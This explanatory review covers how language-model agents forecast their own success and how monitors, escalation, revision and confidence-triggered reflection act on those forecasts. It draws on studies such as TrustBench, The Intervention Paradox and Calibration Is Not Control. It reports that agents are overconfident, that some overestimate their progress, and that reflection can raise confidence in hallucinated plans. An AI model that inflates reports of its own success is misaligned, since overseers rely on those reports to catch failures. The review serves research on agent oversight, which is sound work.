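On long web-research tasks, models' forecasts of success became better calibrated and much better at ranking successful runs above failed ones, but only at the very end. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters. Halfway through runs of at least eleven steps, the models' stated confidence averaged 77%, although only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65% and expected calibration error (ECE) had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34, but the models were still badly overconfident.

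Part of the contrast with Lin and colleagues comes from how the two studies measure position. Li and colleagues measured it as a fraction of the finished run, so the halfway point and the end include the same runs, and the success rate stays at 31%. When position is measured by step number, successful runs drop out as they finish, and the success rate among the remaining runs falls. Measuring by fraction shows how the same runs develop, but it can't be used for live monitoring because a run's final length isn't known until it ends. The difference in measurement doesn't explain the whole contrast, since Qwen's late overconfidence on HotpotQA appeared under both methods.

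In the web-research runs, stated confidence had an average AUROC of at most 0.60 halfway through, below 0.70 after 90% of the steps, and 0.85 at the last step. Averaging stated confidence over time or combining it with token probabilities hardly helped before the last step.

Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to changes of direction. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried four searches, then rose to 85% when it opened the Wikipedia page of Francis L. Bartels, the right answer. The low figures were for searches that the agent was about to abandon. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, 87% of runs included at least one change of direction.

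Before the agent's last change of direction, the correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation was 0.3 to 0.5. This fits the explanation, but those later steps were also closer to the answer, and confidence might have become more accurate for that reason alone. Command-line tasks provide some further support, since agents changed direction less often there and three of the models reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point.

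Whether an agent's confidence becomes more accurate during a programming task varies by model. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models to forecast their chance of success after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident.

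Ranking, measured by AUROC, improved over the course of the task for every OpenAI model except GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would go on to solve. It then fell below its starting value as they slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models ranked their successes and failures significantly better after submitting their work than at the first step. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

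In the most encouraging result, Yang and colleagues found that newer models working in simulated homes and offices forecast the final outcome more accurately as a task proceeded, even though they increasingly overestimated what they had already achieved. The researchers told the models at every turn how many decisions they had left. This may have helped, because an agent can lower its forecast when too few steps remain to finish the task.

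## What is gained when a low score stops or changes an action?

Stopping or changing an action because of a low score can raise an agent's success rate, but can also lower it, even when the score predicts failure well. The result depends on how many runs the intervention saves from failure and how many it causes to fail. In the studies so far, agents gained most from reconsidering a doubtful action before taking it, and lost most when a monitor interrupted work that was going well.

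### Possible responses

Cleanlab's documentation suggests replacing a low-scoring answer with a stock phrase, escalating the case to a person, or generating the output again. An agent can also ask the user or look for more evidence.

- **Abstaining** keeps a wrong answer from the user but leaves the request unanswered.
- **Asking the user** helps when the request is ambiguous. Lin and colleagues describe a rule that picks the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about what the user wants, and asks it only if that reduction is worth the interruption. If two evening flights are equally likely, asking which one the customer wants settles the matter, while asking about seats settles nothing.
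- **Verifying** brings in new evidence, such as a second database lookup. It can expose mistakes that resampling misses.
- **Regenerating** costs only another model call, but the model may make the same mistake again.
- **Escalating** pays only if the person is likely to do better than the agent by enough to cover the cost of their time. Some cases that baffle the agent will baffle the person too.

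Timing affects all of these. A person who takes over before the agent cancels a ticket can still choose any flight, but after the cancellation the old fare may be gone.

### Escalation and revision in customer service

Huang and Mueller tested two of these responses on τ²-bench. The customer-service agent used GPT-5, and Cleanlab's scorer used GPT-4.1-mini to rate each message and tool call before it took effect.

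In the escalation test, a case went to a person as soon as one of the agent's outputs scored below the threshold. Huang and Mueller measured the failure rate among the cases the agent kept. In the revision test, the agent kept every case. When an output scored too low, the model received the same input again, along with the rejected output and the scorer's explanation of what was wrong. The new output replaced the old one only if it scored higher.

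Huang and Mueller report improvements in all three domains and say failure rates fell by "up to 50%". They don't say which of the two tests produced that figure, and they show the results for each domain only in charts. Their text also omits the share of cases escalated, so the benefit of escalation is hard to judge.

Suppose an agent handles 100 cases and fails 30. A scorer escalates 40 cases, including 21 of the failures. The agent fails 9 of the remaining 60, so its failure rate halves from 30% to 15%. But it resolves 51 cases instead of 70, and staff handle 40, including 19 the agent would have resolved. If the agent instead revised its low-scoring actions, and this halved its failure rate, it would resolve 85 cases and staff would handle none.

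Escalation could also reduce failures partly because longer conversations are more likely to be escalated. If each message has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, a conversation with five agent messages has a 23% chance of escalation and one with twenty has a 64% chance. Longer runs on τ²-bench fail more often, so even random scores would tend to lower the failure rate among the cases the agent keeps. A fair test would compare the scorer with random escalation at the same rate per message, but Huang and Mueller describe no such comparison. They also write that lower thresholds reduced failures more, "as expected". Under their rule, however, a lower threshold escalates fewer cases, which should reduce failures less.

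The examples of revision are plausible. In one task, the agent first tried to send several order lookups at once. After revision, it sent only the first, which found the right order. In another, it tried to look up a fleece jacket for a customer who wanted a wool coat, then revised this to explain that there were no coats but some fleeces. In a third, it was about to fetch unnecessary details about a customer returning a camera, but after revision it asked what the customer wanted to do with the order. All three tasks had failed without revision and succeeded with it. However, agents vary from run to run, and some failed tasks would succeed on a second attempt anyway. The airline domain has only 50 tasks, so a drop from 12 failures to 6 would halve the failure rate but could easily be due to chance.

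Huang and Mueller repeated both tests with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent and the simulated customer, which made the agent and the customer more prone to mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini also scored the agent's messages, so the scorer was more likely to share the agent's errors.

### Does TrustBench test actions?

*Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) reports a much larger effect, an 87% reduction in harmful actions. TrustBench checks an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out.

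TrustBench first calibrates the agent's stated confidence. It collects this confidence on existing questions, and a small Llama model judges each answer for correctness, informativeness and consistency. Isotonic regression then fits a separate curve for each agent and field that converts stated confidence into the judge's expected score. Because the curves are fitted to the judge's scores, the calibration can be no more accurate than those scores.

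In use, the system combines the corrected confidence with checks that need no reference answer, such as whether a cited source exists and is recent enough:

trust = 0.3 × corrected confidence + 0.7 × result of the checks

A medical answer with a corrected confidence of 0.9 but a score of 0.2 on the checks gets a trust score of 0.41. Depending on the trust score, the system allows the action, issues a warning or blocks it. Plugins adapt the checks to a field. The healthcare plugin looks for evidence from trusted sources such as PubMed and the World Health Organization, and the finance plugin compares references with regulatory filings. The median check took less than 200 milliseconds, fast enough for a live conversation.

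The experiments, however, tested answers rather than actions, so their results are evidence about filtering bad answers. MedQA consists of medical exam questions, FinQA of questions that require calculations from financial data, and TruthfulQA of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. None of these tests involves prescribing a drug, moving money or changing a file. Sharma and colleagues counted unsafe dosage advice, noncompliant transactions and false statements as harmful actions, although answering a FinQA question involves no transaction.

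The 87% figure, like the reductions in Cleanlab's test of five designs, covers only bad outputs. The researchers started with outputs they had already identified as harmful and measured how many remained. They write that agents still completed most tasks and that false blocks were rare, but give no figures for either.

In the ablation, corrected confidence alone reduced harmful outputs only marginally, so nearly all the benefit came from the added checks. Using a plugin outside its field raised the harm rate by a relative 25% to 35%. If 13% of harmful outputs get past the right plugin, about 16% to 18% would get past the wrong one.

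### Setting a threshold from costs

The best threshold depends on what an error costs and what a review costs. Lim and Mueller present their 0.8 only as an example. Suppose a wrong refund costs a company $40 on average and having an employee check a refund costs $4. If a refund has a probability *p* of being right, letting it through costs (1 − *p*) × $40 on average. Checking is cheaper when that exceeds $4, which happens when *p* is below 0.9. In general,

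threshold = 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

This is a version of a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. It assumes the score is the true probability that an output is right, so a company with poorly calibrated scores should instead use the share of right outputs it has observed at each score. The table does this for 1,000 invented refunds.

| Score | Refunds | Share right | Cost if nobody checks | Cost of checking all |
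|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 500 | 98% | $400 | $2,000 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 250 | 92% | $800 | $1,000 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 150 | 80% | $1,200 | $600 |
| Below 0.70 | 100 | 50% | $2,000 | $400 |

Checking saves more than it costs in the bottom two rows, so the company should set the threshold at 0.85. Its total cost is then $2,200, compared with $4,400 with no checks and $4,000 with a check on every refund. The company still pays out 30 wrong refunds, because finding them would cost more than paying them.

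The calculation assumes that employees catch every error. If they miss a fifth of the wrong refunds, a review prevents only $32 of the $40 loss on average, and the break-even probability falls from 0.9 to 0.875. That doesn't change the threshold here, but checking could become pointless if employees missed many more errors.

Different actions need different thresholds. If a review costs $4 and an email to the wrong customer costs $400, the break-even probability is 0.99, and the company should check even emails in the top row. If a mistaken database lookup costs ten cents, the review is never worthwhile. A single threshold would either waste money on reviewing lookups or let too many bad emails out.

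### False alarms and self-repair

False alarms add up when a scorer grades every step, as they do for a live detector. If it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 steps is

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45

To interrupt only 5% of sound 30-step runs, the scorer would need a false alarm rate of about 0.17% per step. The same rate interrupts fewer runs if the alarms tend to fall in the same ones. A developer can also reduce interruptions by scoring only steps with lasting consequences. If three of the 30 steps change anything outside the conversation, scoring only those three with a 2% false alarm rate per step interrupts about 6% of sound runs.

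Even a correct alarm may be unnecessary, because agents often repair their own errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents that used websites and desktop applications. Two language models proposed the labels and three researchers checked them. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors without help. Among recoveries with a known start and end, the median length was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, and the longest was 78.

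On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 46%. Repairing only some of the errors in a task was of little use. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired only some, and 21% when they repaired none.

Duan and colleagues then trained ReCoF to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. It was right in 74% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. Their published figures imply that always predicting recovery would have been right in 56% to 67%. A system could use ReCoF to let the agent continue when recovery seems likely, but the researchers didn't test any intervention, so they don't know whether this would lead to more completed tasks. Letting the agent continue is also a bad policy when its next step could do permanent damage.

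### What conformal methods can guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single best guess with a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. It needs examples with known answers and a misfit score, which measures how poorly each option fits. Suppose the developer of a flight-booking agent has 99 past requests, each with a known correct flight. The method sorts the misfit scores of those correct flights and takes the 90th smallest as a cutoff, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. For a new request, the set contains every flight with a misfit score no higher than the cutoff. If the set contains one flight, the agent books it, and if it contains several, the agent asks the customer. KnowNo, a robot planner from 2023, uses the same principle to decide when to ask for help.

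The guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated. Poor scores only make the sets larger, so the agent asks more often. But the guarantee is an average over requests, so the method may do much worse than 90% on unusual ones. It also requires the new request and the old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

An agent's steps violate that condition. What the agent sees at step 10 depends on what it did at steps 1 to 9, and a mistake can lead it into situations unlike any in the calibration data. Changing the threshold can also do this, because an agent that asks more questions will have different conversations.

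Even if the guarantee holds at every single step, it weakens over a run. If each step has an error rate of at most *α*, the general limit for *T* steps is

chance of at least one error ≤ *T* × *α*

With 30 steps at 2% each, the limit is 60%. This is higher than the 45% for independent alarms because it has to hold for every form of dependence between them. With 20 steps at 5% each, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. To keep the total below 10% over 30 steps, each step would need a limit of 0.33%, and the method above would then need at least 299 labelled examples to exclude any option.

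One way around this is to calibrate on whole runs, since separate tasks can be exchangeable even when the steps within them are not. Lin and colleagues also cite a method that jointly sets the thresholds for all stages of a fixed pipeline. Either method's guarantee would apply only while the tasks and the agent stay much the same.

### Why the risk of failure is not enough

Two runs can be equally likely to fail and still need different responses. Opening the wrong file is easy to undo, while an email sent to the wrong person may do lasting harm. A monitor should therefore block an email at a much lower risk of error than a file lookup. An alarm raised after the email is sent may achieve nothing.

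The relevant quantity is the intervention advantage, the gain in expected utility *U* from intervention *i* given the history *h*:

*A*ᵢ(*h*) = E[*U* | intervene, *h*] − E[*U* | continue, *h*]

Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and stopping 0, and handing over to a stronger agent subtracts 0.05. Two runs each have a 20% chance of success, so continuing either one is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. In the first, the agent has opened the wrong file, and a stronger agent would succeed 90% of the time. Handing over is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.75, which is 1.35 more than continuing. In the second, the agent has sent a confidential email to the wrong person, and the stronger agent also has a 20% chance of success. Handing over is worth 0.05 less than continuing, and stopping is the best choice. A score that estimates the chance of failure would be 0.8 in both runs, even though the best action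 differs.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed runs in the household simulator ALFWorld to a chosen point and then tried every option from there: continuing, handing over to an expert, or quitting. When the estimated risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the risk score didn't show which of the two was better. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't change the quality of the decisions.

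The monitor did better when it was trained to predict the value of intervening instead of predicting failure. With the same inputs and type of model, this change cut the average loss in utility, compared with the best choice, from 0.51 to 0.09. These tests used an ideal expert, so Zhang and colleagues also ran 300 new tasks in which GPT-5.4 took over from a small model.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
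|---|---|---|
| Act on predicted failure | 48% | 37% |
| Act on predicted benefit | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

The better policy completed more tasks with fewer handovers. But under the researchers' scoring, its average utility was only 0.03 above that of quitting every task at once, because a failure subtracted as much as a success added. Its advantage may come partly from quitting at better times. The gains were small on HotpotQA and a set of school mathematics problems, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer. Collecting the training data roughly doubled the cost of running the tasks, since each option needs its own run. It also requires an environment that a developer can rewind.

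### When an accurate warning does harm

An intervention can also damage a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The table compares each agent's result without intervention with its best result among four versions of the intervention.

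| Agent model | HotpotQA: alone | HotpotQA: best intervention | ALFWorld: alone | ALFWorld: best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

On GAIA, every version lowered every agent's success rate. Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with three rates. Let *p* be the agent's failure rate without help, *r* the share of failures that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it spoils. Then

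change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

The change is positive only when the failure rate *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the intervention rescued about 12% of failures (*r*) and spoiled about 56% of successes (*d*), so it could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and the full test showed a small gain. The researchers recommend running such a pilot before any deployment. This is sound advice, but if an agent succeeds on only one task in ten, the pilot will yield very few successes from which to estimate *d*.

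Most of the harm on HotpotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. Undoing that answer led the agent to doubt it and begin a needless search, which could set off further alarms. Adjusting the threshold didn't solve the problem. The best threshold for Qwen still gave 54%, three points lower than without interventions, and a rule that allowed interventions only after step 5 gave 53%.

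Better prediction would bring only limited gains. When the researchers counted only interventions on runs that would have failed, success on HotpotQA rose by 4 to 8 points. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11 points. Nobody has a perfect selector, but choosing between finished runs cannot derail either of them. It isn't an option when each run changes a real account.

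### Agents that act on their own uncertainty

An agent can also use uncertainty to decide when to use a tool. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2024) describes a method called UALA, in which the model first answers from memory. If its token probabilities show too much uncertainty, it searches Wikipedia or Google, and if it is still uncertain, it can ask a person. For HotpotQA, Han and colleagues set the uncertainty limit so that 90% of the correct answers in a calibration set fell below it. This controls how often the agent looks up something it already knows, but not how often it keeps a wrong answer.

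On 500 HotpotQA questions, a ChatGPT model from 2023 gave these results:

| Method | Correct | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without tools | 34.8% | 0 |
| Majority vote of nine answers | 39.4% | 0 |
| ReAct | 32.0% | 2,114 |
| UALA | 38.2% | 403 |
| UALA with a person to ask | 41.4% | 403 |

UALA used 81% fewer tool calls than ReAct and was more accurate. But ReAct did worse than the same model without any tools, so much of UALA's advantage came from avoiding unhelpful searches. The majority vote made no searches and did slightly better than UALA, but it needed nine answers per question. The "person" in the last row was the benchmark's answer key, so real experts would probably add less. Stronger models may make better use of their searches.

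Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use stated confidence to decide when an agent should think again. At each step, the agent proposes an action, states its confidence and explains its doubts. These notes stay in its memory, so later steps can take them into account. If the confidence is below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 1, the agent reconsiders the action three times in parallel, with its own doubts as a guide. Each candidate action then receives the score

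*S*(*a*) = (1/3) × sum of the confidences in the attempts that chose *a*

If two attempts choose to open a drawer, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and a third chooses to search the fridge, with a confidence of 0.95, then opening the drawer scores 0.57 and searching the fridge scores 0.32, so the agent opens the drawer. If even the best score is below the threshold, an agent that has been working from a shortened history reloads the full record and reconsiders again.

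| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflection without a confidence trigger | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Agreement among samples | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Agentic UQ | 74.3% | 42.9% |

More than half of the improvement over ReAct comes from sampling several answers and using the most consistent one. The confidence notes and targeted reflection appear to add the rest. The gain was much smaller on DeepResearch Bench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro grades research reports. The score rose from 50.62 to 51.97 with the same underlying model, and it reached 52.09 with GPT-5.1.

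The method corrected far more runs than it spoiled. Zhang and colleagues write that it corrected 14.3% of ReAct's failures and spoiled 3.6% of its successes. These are probably shares of all tasks, because the difference between them is exactly the 10.7-point gain on ALFWorld. If so, the method corrected about 39% of the failures and spoiled about 6% of the successes. By the formula of Vasudev and colleagues, it would then help any agent that fails more than about 13% of the time, while their own intervention with Qwen would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The two studies used different models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the form of the intervention matters. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the agent reconsiders an action before taking it and can use its own reasons for doubt, instead of receiving only a warning from outside.

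Reflection can also make the trust score less reliable. It raised the agent's confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones, partly because confidence in successful runs was already high. In some failed runs, reflection made the agent more confident in a hallucinated plan. A system that approves an action because the agent's confidence rose after reflection could therefore let through some of the worst mistakes. Using a separate scorer or rechecking the evidence would be a safer final check.
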